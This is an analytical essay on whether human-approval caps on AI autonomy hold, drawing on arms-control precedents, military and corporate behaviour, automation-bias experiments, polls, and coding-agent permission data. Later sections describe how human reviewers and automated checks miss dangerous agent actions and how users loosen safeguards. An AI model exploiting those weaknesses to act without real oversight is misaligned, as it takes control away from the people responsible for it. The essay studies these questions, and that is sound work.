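Two legal scholars have tried to explain why some weapons bans succeed. Sean Watts looks at six features of a weapon: how effective it is, how new, how widely armies have deployed it, whether ordinary medicine can treat its wounds, how far it upsets the balance of power, and how notorious it is. Rebecca Crootof lists eight factors, some of which overlap with his. She adds the wording of the ban, which should be narrow and clear; any earlier rules on the same weapon; and whether the countries that make or use the weapon support the ban. Both consider effectiveness about the most important factor, as Scharre and Lamberth do.

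Governments adopted the 1995 ban on blinding lasers before any army had used such a weapon in war. It forbids lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so it depends on the weapon's purpose rather than on a technical limit that engineers might soon surpass. Armies kept lasers for temporarily dazzling people, measuring distance and guiding bombs. The ban took away little that they needed, because a soldier close enough to blind an enemy with a laser could usually shoot them.

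Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic proposed the ban on permanently blinding lasers in 2015 as a model for prohibiting autonomous weapons. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, replied that they had overlooked crucial differences. One difference is clear from *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), where Crootof expects states to refuse to give up autonomous weapons because they are lawful and uniquely effective. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, was also pessimistic about a treaty in the near future, mainly because nobody yet knew how effective the weapons would be. The war in Ukraine has since reduced that uncertainty, and drones that can finish an attack despite jamming have proved useful enough to make a ban even harder.

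### Which type of rule is a cap on AI?

A rule that AI may act only with human approval is a conditional use rule, like the submarine rule, which let a captain sink a ship after meeting certain conditions. A rule that AI may never launch nuclear weapons, which a Senate committee wrote into its draft defence bill, is an absolute use ban. On the treaty record, conditional use rules are the weakest type, and absolute use bans are much stronger.

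One could object that this distinction is only a matter of wording. A rule that AI may act only with approval also bans it from acting without approval, and a ban on launch by AI also means that nuclear weapons may be launched if a person decides to. The landmine and cluster munitions treaties state their bans at the front with the words "never under any circumstances" and put the exceptions in the definitions.

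But the two AI rules also differ in substance. A submarine on patrol carried the same torpedoes whether or not its captain meant to obey the rule, so only a decision at sea determined whether a sinking was lawful. An AI agent that needs approval for payments is in a similar position if it already has access to the account and is waiting for a click. The approval rule also invites exceptions for small sums, urgent cases and routine work, and each exception makes the next easier to justify. A ban on launch by AI needs no exceptions, and a government can comply by never connecting AI to the launch system, much as an army can avoid using gas by keeping it in a guarded depot.

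The ban on gas was helped by the fact that enemies could see a violation and respond to it, but the launch ban lacks this support. Scharre and Lamberth note that a rival probably could not observe limits on AI in nuclear command. A government that discovered a breach would also gain little by handing its own launch decisions to a machine. The ban therefore depends on each government's own wish to stay in control, which has been strong so far.

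The possession bans have the best record in the table, which offers some encouragement to supporters of a capability halt. But each of those treaties covered a narrow class of weapon that most members could manage without. A closer precedent would be a ban on possessing something that many governments badly wanted. The 1987 missile treaty is probably the nearest example, since both sides destroyed working missiles. It lasted 32 years, but it bound only two countries, and China was free to build the same missiles throughout.

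Some approval rules could gain some of the strength of a possession ban. If a company never gives an agent the payment password, no hurried employee can let the agent pay by itself, and removing the limit takes a deliberate decision by whoever holds the password. The company would lose some speed, and it could still hand over the password later. But the rule would no longer depend on every operator following it, and Morrow's data suggest that rules are most likely to fail when they depend on individual operators.

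## Organisations: why armed forces and firms keep or remove the human

An officer who hands a decision to a machine may have to answer for the result in court, while a manager who does the same has usually cut costs and may get a bonus. If that difference holds generally, military precedents will make limits on AI autonomy look firmer than they would be in firms.

### What officers have to lose

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be criminally liable for subordinates' war crimes that the commander should have known about and did nothing to stop. Nobody can discipline a machine or question it at a court martial, so a commander who relies on one takes on liability for behaviour that is hard to control. Armed forces also train people to act only on orders, and they fear weapons that go off without orders (the "never" half of the always/never dilemma). Officers also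 owe much of their standing to their role in deciding when to use force.

These motives can also favour machines. A machine doesn't panic or mutiny, so a government that distrusts its own officers may prefer one. Accountability is also less consistent in practice than in law. The captain of the Vincennes, which shot down the Iranian airliner, later received the Legion of Merit for his period in command. Concern for status leads officers to protect the jobs they value, which may not be the ones where human judgement matters most.

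### Submarines, bombers and gas

The best-known test of whether military culture restrains armed forces is the political scientist Jeffrey Legro's *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994). Legro asks why some accidental breaches of wartime limits led to escalation and others did not. He compares Britain and Germany in three kinds of warfare that governments had condemned between the wars: submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians, and the use of gas. All the cases come from the same war, so differences in what was at stake can't explain the outcomes.

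Legro compares four explanations of escalation. The first is the confusion of battle. The second is the security dilemma, in which the sides escalate when each fears losing by waiting. The third, traditional organisation theory, predicts that any armed force will press for wider use of a weapon it has routines for using. Legro's own explanation is organisational culture, meaning a service's shared beliefs about the right way to fight.

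On 3 September 1939, a German submarine sank the British liner Athenia despite Hitler's order to follow the submarine rules, and 112 people died. The evening was clear, and the submarine came close enough for its crew to see that the ship had no guns. But Karl Dönitz had trained the crews to attack trade and never to miss an opportunity. Hitler and the head of the navy refused to believe that a German submarine was responsible, while Dönitz thought it quite likely.

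The Royal Navy regarded submarines as scouts that might occasionally attack a warship. The first vessel a British submarine sank by mistake was another British submarine. That December, HMS Salmon found the German liner Bremen within easy range, surfaced, and ordered it to stop for a search, but a German aircraft drove the submarine away. The Bremen was carrying troops, so Salmon could lawfully have torpedoed it without warning.

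In the air the two countries swapped roles. The Royal Air Force (RAF) bombed Mönchengladbach in May 1940, and Germany, whose air force planned mainly to support the army, did not retaliate. A stray raid on London by twelve German aircraft killed four people that August, and Britain sent about 100 bombers in reply. The RAF had believed since the First World War that bombing could break an enemy's morale. Churchill had doubted this before the war, but by the summer of 1940 bombers were his main means of striking Germany.

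Neither the British nor the German army liked gas. British officers resented the civilian chemists who came with it, and German generals thought it would clog their supply lines and slow their advance. Gas also needed central control, which clashed with the German habit of leaving decisions to junior commanders. Both sides therefore played down incidents that could have started a gas war. Polish troops used mustard gas on German soldiers in 1939, and General Halder stopped the foreign ministry from making propaganda out of it. When German bombs released mustard gas from an American ship at Bari in 1943, the Allies tried to hide it.

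Legro scores the theories on seven outcomes. Culture fits all seven and traditional organisation theory fits three. The other two explanations fit two each.

Treaties do not explain the pattern well. The submarine rules had the firmest legal standing of the three but broke down first. No treaty protected cities from bombers, yet Britain and Germany mostly refrained from bombing them for nine months. *Which norms matter?* (Legro 1997) scores each prohibition on how specific, durable and widely accepted it was, and again finds that the services' own cultures predict behaviour better than these scores do.

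Desch argues in *Culture Clash* that cultural theories may usefully supplement realist theories but do not replace them. Realist theories explain what states do by their power and security. He thinks cultural scholars have tended to choose cases that cannot show which theory is better. Duffield, Farrell and colleagues (1999) debate this with him in *Isms and Schisms*. Duffield objects that Desch expects cultural theories to explain their hardest cases but does not expect the same of realism. Duffield thinks the test should be whether a culture continues to shape behaviour after the circumstances that produced it have changed.

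Desch's objection partly holds against Legro. Culture and traditional organisation theory both correctly predict three of the seven outcomes, so only the other four can distinguish between them. Two of those four concern gas, where fear of retaliation is an obvious rival explanation. A third is Germany's failure to retaliate for the early British raids, which Legro accepts was partly due to Hitler's hope of peace with Britain. The most useful evidence, which meets Duffield's test, is the British response to reports of Japanese gas attacks in China. In 1942 the army ignored the reports because India was vulnerable if gas warfare spread. By 1944 India was no longer at risk, but the chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence, although Germany could even then have retaliated with gas in Europe.

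If Legro is right, the result only partly supports the idea that military culture favours human control. Doctrine led the services to hold back weapons that did not suit their way of fighting, but submarines suited the German navy, which followed its doctrine over a direct order from Hitler. A service that believes it wins by speed may disregard a rule requiring human approval, as Dönitz's captains disregarded the rules on passenger liners.

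### Pilots and drones

American pilots did not welcome drones. In 2008 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, said that getting more surveillance aircraft to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had been "like pulling teeth". He recalled that in 1992, when he ran the CIA, the Air Force had refused to share the cost of an aircraft without a pilot. Drone crews' careers suffered. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that drone pilots had been promoted at below-average rates in 20 of 24 promotion rounds since 2006. In 2013 the Pentagon created a medal for drone and cyber operators that outranked the Bronze Star, then withdrew it two months later after veterans protested.

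Service culture also affected how much the US armed forces automated their drones. The Army bought a drone closely related to the Air Force's Predator, had it take off and land automatically, and let enlisted soldiers operate it. The Air Force had trained pilots fly the Predator and land it by hand, although landing accidents regularly caused losses. The Navy's experimental X-47B drone landed itself on an aircraft carrier in 2013, but three years later the Navy turned the drone's planned successor into a refuelling tanker. Critics suspected pilots of protecting their role in strike missions, but the Navy also needed tankers because it was using fighters to refuel other fighters.

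The Air Force stopped resisting drones once commanders in two wars wanted them overhead all day. By 2011 it was training more drone pilots than fighter and bomber pilots combined. In his history *Air Force UAVs* (2010), Thomas Ehrhard also doubts that prejudice among pilots explains the earlier failures, and gives more weight to cost, politics and technology that did not work.

The pilots had defended their place in the cockpit. A person still flew the Predator and fired its missiles, often from a base in Nevada. The pilots' reluctance is therefore weak evidence about whether officers would defend human approval of each attack. Troops on the ground had a different reason for wanting pilots nearby. A 2019 study by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider, which Lushenko's survey below draws on, found that soldiers preferred crewed aircraft when their comrades were under fire.

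Slow adoption can also look like restraint. Perry World House argues that armed forces gain an advantage from a technology mainly by working it into their training, doctrine and routines. It expects this to take years, so agreements reached now would cover military uses of AI that are still unsettled. An army that has not yet reorganised around autonomous weapons may keep people in charge for now without having made a decision to do so.

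### What officers tell researchers

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed a small group of officers in October 2023 at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI technology that the army was using in a large war, and rated how much they trusted it. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including how precise the technology was, who controlled it, how many civilians died and which other countries had it.

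On a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust), the officers gave an average of 0.68 when people and the AI shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous, both above the midpoint. Full autonomy reduced trust most when the AI was carrying out strikes. But officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control, so more human involvement did not always increase trust.

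Civilian deaths affected officers' trust far more than autonomy did. Trust fell by 0.31 when deaths rose from the lowest level to the highest, and by about 0.09 when control went from shared to fully autonomous. Officers with these priorities might well accept an autonomous weapon if they believed it would kill fewer civilians.

International regulation raised trust by roughly as much as full autonomy reduced it. There was also weaker evidence that officers who supported congressional approval trusted AI more. Lushenko suggests this may be because political approval helps shield commanders from blame. That fits the argument from command responsibility, but it also shows a way around it, since an officer who fears carrying the blame alone may be content if a legislature or a treaty shares it.

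The officers' answers did not depend on whether China, Russia or an American ally had also adopted the technology. This counts against the view that officers embrace automation because rivals have it, although they might answer differently if they were losing a war to a rival rather than filling in a questionnaire. The study was also meant to measure trust in AI for strategic decisions, but its scenario described technology that troops were using in the field.

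Finnish officers set a looser condition. *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* reports 2023 and 2025 surveys of students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course, who strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks as long as a human stayed on the loop. A ship's gun in automatic mode meets that condition if a sailor is watching it and can switch it off.

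### Why firms drop a reviewer

Firms have an obvious reason to remove human review, which is to save wages, but some have also found that the reviewer was making decisions worse. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), studied 15 companies that introduced a computer-scored test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers could overrule the test, but employees left sooner if they were hired by managers who did so more often. In a randomised experiment at an American car-loan company, Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams found that loans approved by an algorithm earned about 10% more profit than loans approved by people and had fewer defaults.

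Both studies cover frequent, similar decisions whose results a company can measure within months or a few years. They are much weaker evidence about rare decisions, where a firm might wait decades to learn whether its reviewers judged well. They also measure success by the firm's own standard, and an algorithm that earns more on each loan partly by charging higher interest is not obviously better for the borrower.

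Firms also remove human reviewers to move faster. In May 2025 NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of the privacy and social risks of new features. Previously, product teams could not launch a feature until staff had reviewed and approved it. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep people for new and complex ones. Since Meta would decide what counted as low-risk, it could automate more reviews without formally lifting that limit.

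Liability often gives firms little reason to keep human reviewers, because many errors cost little. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its website chatbot, which had misinformed a passenger about refunds for bereavement fares, and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. Air Canada would have to lose many such cases before the payments matched the salary of one person checking the chatbot's answers.

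Where the law does require a reviewer, a firm can comply with very little of the reviewer's time. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had selected the claims, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna disputed the report and said the process sped up payment for routine tests.

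### Two reversals

YouTube removed much of its human review in March 2020, when the pandemic sent its moderators home. It let software take down videos that a person would normally have checked first, and accepted that the software would make more mistakes.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | about 166,000 | about 325,000 |
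| Videos restored on appeal | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 49% |

By September YouTube was bringing the moderators back. Known mistakes had risen from about 0.7% of removals to 1.4%, still a small share, though this excludes wrongful removals that nobody appealed. The company had a strong reason to care even so, because its business depends on the people whose videos it was deleting. They could see the error at once, complain in public and take their work elsewhere.

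The Swedish payments company Klarna reversed course more slowly. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, doing the work of 700 people and resolving requests in under two minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to that year's profit. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna started hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person.

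But Klarna didn't go back to its old arrangement. By late 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 people. The new staff served customers who asked for a person, and they did not approve the assistant's answers. Competition for customers had restored access to a human, with a fraction of the former staff, but that is a much weaker limit than a cap on the assistant's autonomy.

### Commander and manager compared

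| | Armed forces | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| How often decisions arise | Seldom in peacetime, constantly in a large war | Often thousands of times a day |
| Cost of delay | Usually small, but sometimes a ship and its crew | Small each time, but it adds up every day |
| Who pays for an error | Civilians, the force's own troops, and sometimes the officer | Customers first, then the firm if they sue or leave |
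| What the human costs | Little beside the weapon, unless operators are scarce | Often most of the cost of the decision |
| What rivals do | Hard to see before a war | Visible in prices and speed of service |

The table favours the view that firms will drop human approval sooner than armies will. A firm learns every quarter whether a competitor's prices are lower, while an army may go decades without learning whether its caution would lose a war. But the pressure on an army comes all at once and can be far stronger than anything a firm faces, whereas an insurer that is slow to pay claims loses customers over several years.

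Armed forces also save labour when they can. The Air Force estimated that it needed well over 150 people to keep one Predator or Reaper drone in the air around the clock, and a large share of them watched and interpreted video. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to have software do some of the watching. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the army's 18th Airborne Corps used the resulting system in exercises. The corps estimated that about 20 people could match the output of a targeting cell that had employed some 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq.

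The corps hoped to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to pursue or dismiss. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. The officers would still be in the loop, but they would face the same problem of volume as the insurer whose reviewers could not keep up with its AI agent. The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command will face this problem too, given its interest in cheap weapons used in large numbers.

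Some firms keep people involved where the sums are large. In August 2020 Citibank meant to send Revlon's lenders about $8 million in interest and sent them nearly $900 million. Three people had approved the payment. Some lenders refused to return the money, and the bank spent two years in litigation to establish its right to it. Human approval failed to prevent the error, but the case shows why banks require it for big payments. Mistakes are expensive and hard to reverse, and the bank bears the loss.

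Hospitals have kept doctors in charge of reading scans, though software has reduced some of their work. In a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women that Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in 2023, software decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, so a person still looked at every scan. This cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, and they found at least as many cancers as under the usual system of two readers. Airlines keep two pilots partly because of crew rules that they cannot change themselves.

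Armed forces and firms both tend to keep a person when one mistake could badly harm the organisation itself and there are few enough decisions for someone to consider each properly. Launching a nuclear weapon and sending $900 million meet both conditions, unlike choosing among a thousand targets an hour or answering customers' questions about refunds. Most of the work that firms want to give AI agents is closer to the last two examples.

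Command responsibility is rarer in business because courts usually hold the company liable, not the manager who removed the check. British banking is a partial exception. Since 2016, regulators have required banks to name the senior manager responsible for each important activity, and they can fine that person. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over a 2018 computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts. A similar rule for AI agents would give executives a reason to keep a person in charge, similar to the one commanders have, although £81,620 is much less than the annual cost of a department of reviewers.

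## Experiments and surveys: whether human control is real and whether people want it

Regulators can fine an executive who removes a reviewer, but a reviewer who stays may still approve whatever the machine recommends. One cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. People with this bias act on wrong advice or miss problems the system has not flagged. The opposite error is *algorithm aversion*, rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, as the crew of the Vincennes did. If either error is common, then in many of the precedents for keeping a person in the decision, that person had only nominal control.

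### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had finished its testing.

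People changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the rate was about 20% for those who knew least about AI, 25% for those who knew somewhat more, and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge makes them careful.

But changing an answer is not always a mistake, since some of the advice was right. The average participant got only 2.65 of five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice from any source. Participants also gave their own answer before seeing the advice, whereas someone approving an AI agent's payment usually sees the proposal first, which probably makes independent judgment harder.

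In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the first survey. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a picture guide. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of these rounds, and the cadets in 3.9%. Those figures include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 18% for the public and 8% for the cadets.

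The cadets also paid more attention than the public to whether the adviser had finished testing. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when it had and 4.6% when it had not, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

This is encouraging for people who think training can make human control effective, but the study can't show that training made the difference. The cadets were volunteers, they took the test three years after the public did, and they started out better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with the public's 52%. The gap still remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI.

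Kahn and her colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make aversion the more common error. Judging by the number of rounds, however, this figure seems to include rounds in which a person's first answer already matched the advice and there was nothing to change, so it is weak evidence that people distrust AI.

### Experts and people in a hurry

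Medical experts made similar mistakes on a more realistic task. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), they estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, the advice moved their estimate across an important threshold of 25%. It corrected a wrong judgement 29 times and overturned a right one 38 times (about 7% of all assessments). Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. A more accurate AI might have done more good than harm, because the balance depends on how often the advice is wrong.

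Motivation also seems to matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and were trying to finish quickly. Three others tested experts on work like their own and found a much weaker bias. The four studies that found no automation bias also used experts on realistic tasks.

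The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI.

These experiments apply better to office work than to nuclear launch decisions. An employee approving an AI agent's hundredth request of the morning is in much the same position as someone checking annotations online. A missile warning officer has trained for a rare event, can consult colleagues and other sensors, and knows that a mistake could kill millions. No laboratory can reproduce that, so the experiments don't show how often an officer in Petrov's position would judge the warning correctly.

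### Checking an agent's work

Reviewing an AI agent is harder than reviewing a single recommendation, because the agent may have taken dozens of steps. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more of the defects on some tasks than others.

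*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a similar problem with an agent that operates a computer. People who read a long log of its steps missed small errors that had large effects. Closer supervision would also use up the time the agent is meant to save. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) felt that following an agent too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

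These studies are small and give better evidence of how oversight fails than of how often it fails. But the coders in *Looks Fine to Me* were not approving blindly. Reviewers could follow a company rule to run tests before approving anything and still miss the defect.

Review can even add errors. Suppose an AI gets 950 of 1,000 decisions right. A reviewer catches half of the 50 errors but wrongly overrules 3% of the correct decisions. That removes 25 errors and adds about 28. If the AI improves to 990 correct decisions, the same reviewer removes 5 errors and adds about 30. Review may still be worthwhile if the errors it catches are much more harmful than the ones it adds, which is more plausible for large payments than for refunds.

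### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews 41 policies on algorithms such as those that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.

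Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. They are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and often make its results worse when they overrule it. Yet legislators consider controversial algorithms acceptable because a person oversees them. This false reassurance lets agencies adopt tools that might otherwise have faced more scrutiny. When a tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to oversee it.

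If Green is right, some autonomy caps lead to more automation by making it politically possible. In that case, not every rule that requires a human is an example of restraint.

One reply is that oversight fails when organisations design it badly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second. An employer can give reviewers fewer cases, more time and the authority to refuse, and can make correcting a suggestion as easy as accepting it. The cadets' results offer some support for training. People also don't always defer to a machine. A 2018 study by Megan Stevenson, cited in the same work, found that judges in Kentucky at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but then drifted back towards their old habits. This shows only that the judges stopped following the tool, and they may have ignored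 its good advice along with the bad.

Green's proposal is compatible with these replies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the tool suits the task and that the planned form of oversight works, and the public would have a say in whether to approve it. An agency with well-trained reviewers could meet the requirement to show that oversight works. The remaining disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof, as it was with one-person train crews. Most existing rules assume that a human reviewer helps unless someone shows otherwise.

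### Opinion on autonomous weapons

The public cannot easily see how well a human reviewer works, but most people say they want one, especially in war. In December 2020 the polling company Ipsos described weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention to people in 28 countries, and asked how they felt about "the use of such lethal autonomous weapons systems in war". Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that 62% were opposed, 21% in favour and 17% unsure.

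Opposition had been 56% in January 2017 and 61% in a 26-country poll (Ipsos, 2019), though the countries polled changed. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban, commissioned the 2019 and 2021 polls.

A more detailed survey found people more permissive. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), Ipsos asked 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. The least popular use in every country was a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention. But its average rating fell below 4, the midpoint of the seven-point scale, only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89.

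The survey questions differ too much to show whether opinion has softened after four years of full-scale war in Ukraine. The earlier one asked about autonomous weapons in general, while the later one described a defensive system and asked whether it was appropriate. Jungherr and colleagues also found that people who thought AI was good for society were more willing to accept the autonomous system. This belief predicted respondents' answers about four times as strongly as a moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions.

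Americans were also more accepting of military AI when the question described a specific success. In May, Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) told respondents that the US military said it had used AI to identify over 2,000 targets in Iran, at a pace impossible without it. More people supported this than opposed it, although respondents had been sceptical about AI in war in general. The question included the military's case for speed but did not mention how closely anyone had checked the targets.

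### Opinion on civilian decisions

Americans want people involved in important civilian decisions too. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission or parole without human supervision, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked who should read a medical scan if AI were proven more accurate than a human. 81% wanted both, 14% chose a human alone and 3% chose AI alone.

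The Argument, an American magazine, found that in most industries voters oppose a ban on automation, with software engineering and manufacturing as the exceptions. A requirement for human approval may be popular because people want someone to appeal to, rather than because they want to preserve reviewers' jobs.

### The same voters on both kinds of limit

Two American polls in 2026 each asked respondents about both human control and stopping more capable AI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely voters in February, and the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 in June. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and its poll presented the proposed prohibition and the statements about control together under the heading "Keeping Humans in Charge".

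| Statement, shortened | Poll | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity must remain in control of AI and choose what to delegate to it | Future of Life Institute | 83% | 4% |
| Operators must be able to shut down powerful AI promptly | Future of Life Institute | 83% | 3% |
| No development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Future of Life Institute | 69% | 9% |
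| The most powerful AI should have a guaranteed off switch | AI Policy Institute | 86% | 6% |
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it | AI Policy Institute | 82% | 8% |

Limits on AI autonomy and on capability growth are both popular, and in the June poll a conditional halt had almost as much support as an off switch. But people can easily agree with a statement that mentions no drawback, so the questions that forced a choice are more informative.

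The Future of Life Institute showed voters pairs from a list of 33 principles and asked which they supported more. Voters chose human control in 70% of its pairings, more than any other principle, and the prohibition on superintelligence in 43%, which put it 26th. Many of the principles ranked above the prohibition concerned children, privacy and company liability, so its low rank does not mean voters opposed it.

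The AI Policy Institute asked voters about a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. The standards included measures to stop AI from evading human control. Support for a halt was therefore two-thirds lower when the alternative was safeguards rather than no regulation.

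These poll results fit the idea that limits on autonomy are easier to adopt than halts, but neither poll tested an autonomy cap in the strict sense. An off switch lets a system act until someone stops it, and "control" could mean many things. Neither poll asked voters to choose between a halt and a rule that a person must approve an AI's decisions.

We also learn little from the polls about what people would give up for human control. In six questions, the Future of Life Institute set its principles against arguments about their drawbacks. Voters preferred human control by 77% to 11% even against the argument that mandatory oversight would "slow progress and block useful systems". But the poll gave voters no figures for the delay or added expense, and the Quinnipiac question did not include a second fee for the human who reads the scan. Insurance customers could say they want a person to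 review every claim and still choose the company that pays faster and charges less. Landlords removed lift operators even though many passengers distrusted lifts without them.

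## AI agents in use: how much autonomy firms grant

Software developers already choose between human approval and speed many times a day, and their choices are better evidence than poll answers. A coding agent writes programs, runs commands on its user's computer and changes files, and it may stop mid-task to ask permission for the next step. The companies that make these agents record the responses, so there are figures on how often people approve, refuse or turn off the requests.

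Most of the figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which both gain when people give agents more work. The figures also mostly describe programming, where a user can test the result and often undo a mistake. They may therefore overstate how freely a firm would let an agent pay the firm's bills.

### What the permission settings do

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention, so users looked for alternatives. The main settings now are these:

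| Setting | What the agent can do without asking | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask each time | Read files and propose changes | People approve without reading |
| Allow a list | Run the commands a user has approved in advance | One broad entry can allow almost anything |
| Enclosed environment, or "sandbox" | Act freely in an area cut off from other files and the network | Someone has to configure it for each new tool |
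| Automated check ("auto mode") | Anything that a second AI system does not block | The check misses some dangerous actions |
| No checks | Anything the user's account allows | Nothing catches a mistake |

Only the first setting involves a human in every change. The sandbox limits access. According to a comparison of five products that *Let the Agent Do It?* cites, commercial agents often leave users to choose between burdensome manual approval and automated decisions that they can't see into or control much.

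Developers are stricter about actions that are hard to undo or that affect outsiders. OpenAI trained the ChatGPT agent it released in July 2025 to ask before making a purchase and to refuse bank transfers. In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated check looks for destructive commands, such as mass deletion, and for actions aimed outside the user's environment. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer method or asks the user. Anthropic designed the check never to approve sending code or passwords to outsiders, so users who want to send them must leave auto mode or do it by hand.

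*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes stricter rules on a platform for scientific computing. Its agents can edit files in a user's project without asking, but must ask before writing elsewhere, because changes there might alter the agent's own permissions. They must also ask before submitting a computing job, even if the user has turned off routine prompts. The developers have not moved any class of action to "autopilot", the platform's highest level of autonomy.

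### How users change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported on millions of interactions with the company's models. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. Users who had reached 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Some of this difference may exist because people who dislike autonomy stopped using the product before then.

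In Anthropic's study, the longest 0.1% of stretches of unattended work also grew, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, while the median stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks existing models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt, so experienced users may have switched to monitoring its work and intervening when needed.

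By the summer, many users had loosened their settings considerably. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people approved 97% of permission prompts and started a quarter of interactive sessions with the prompts turned off. About half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

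Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and, once in each session, replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

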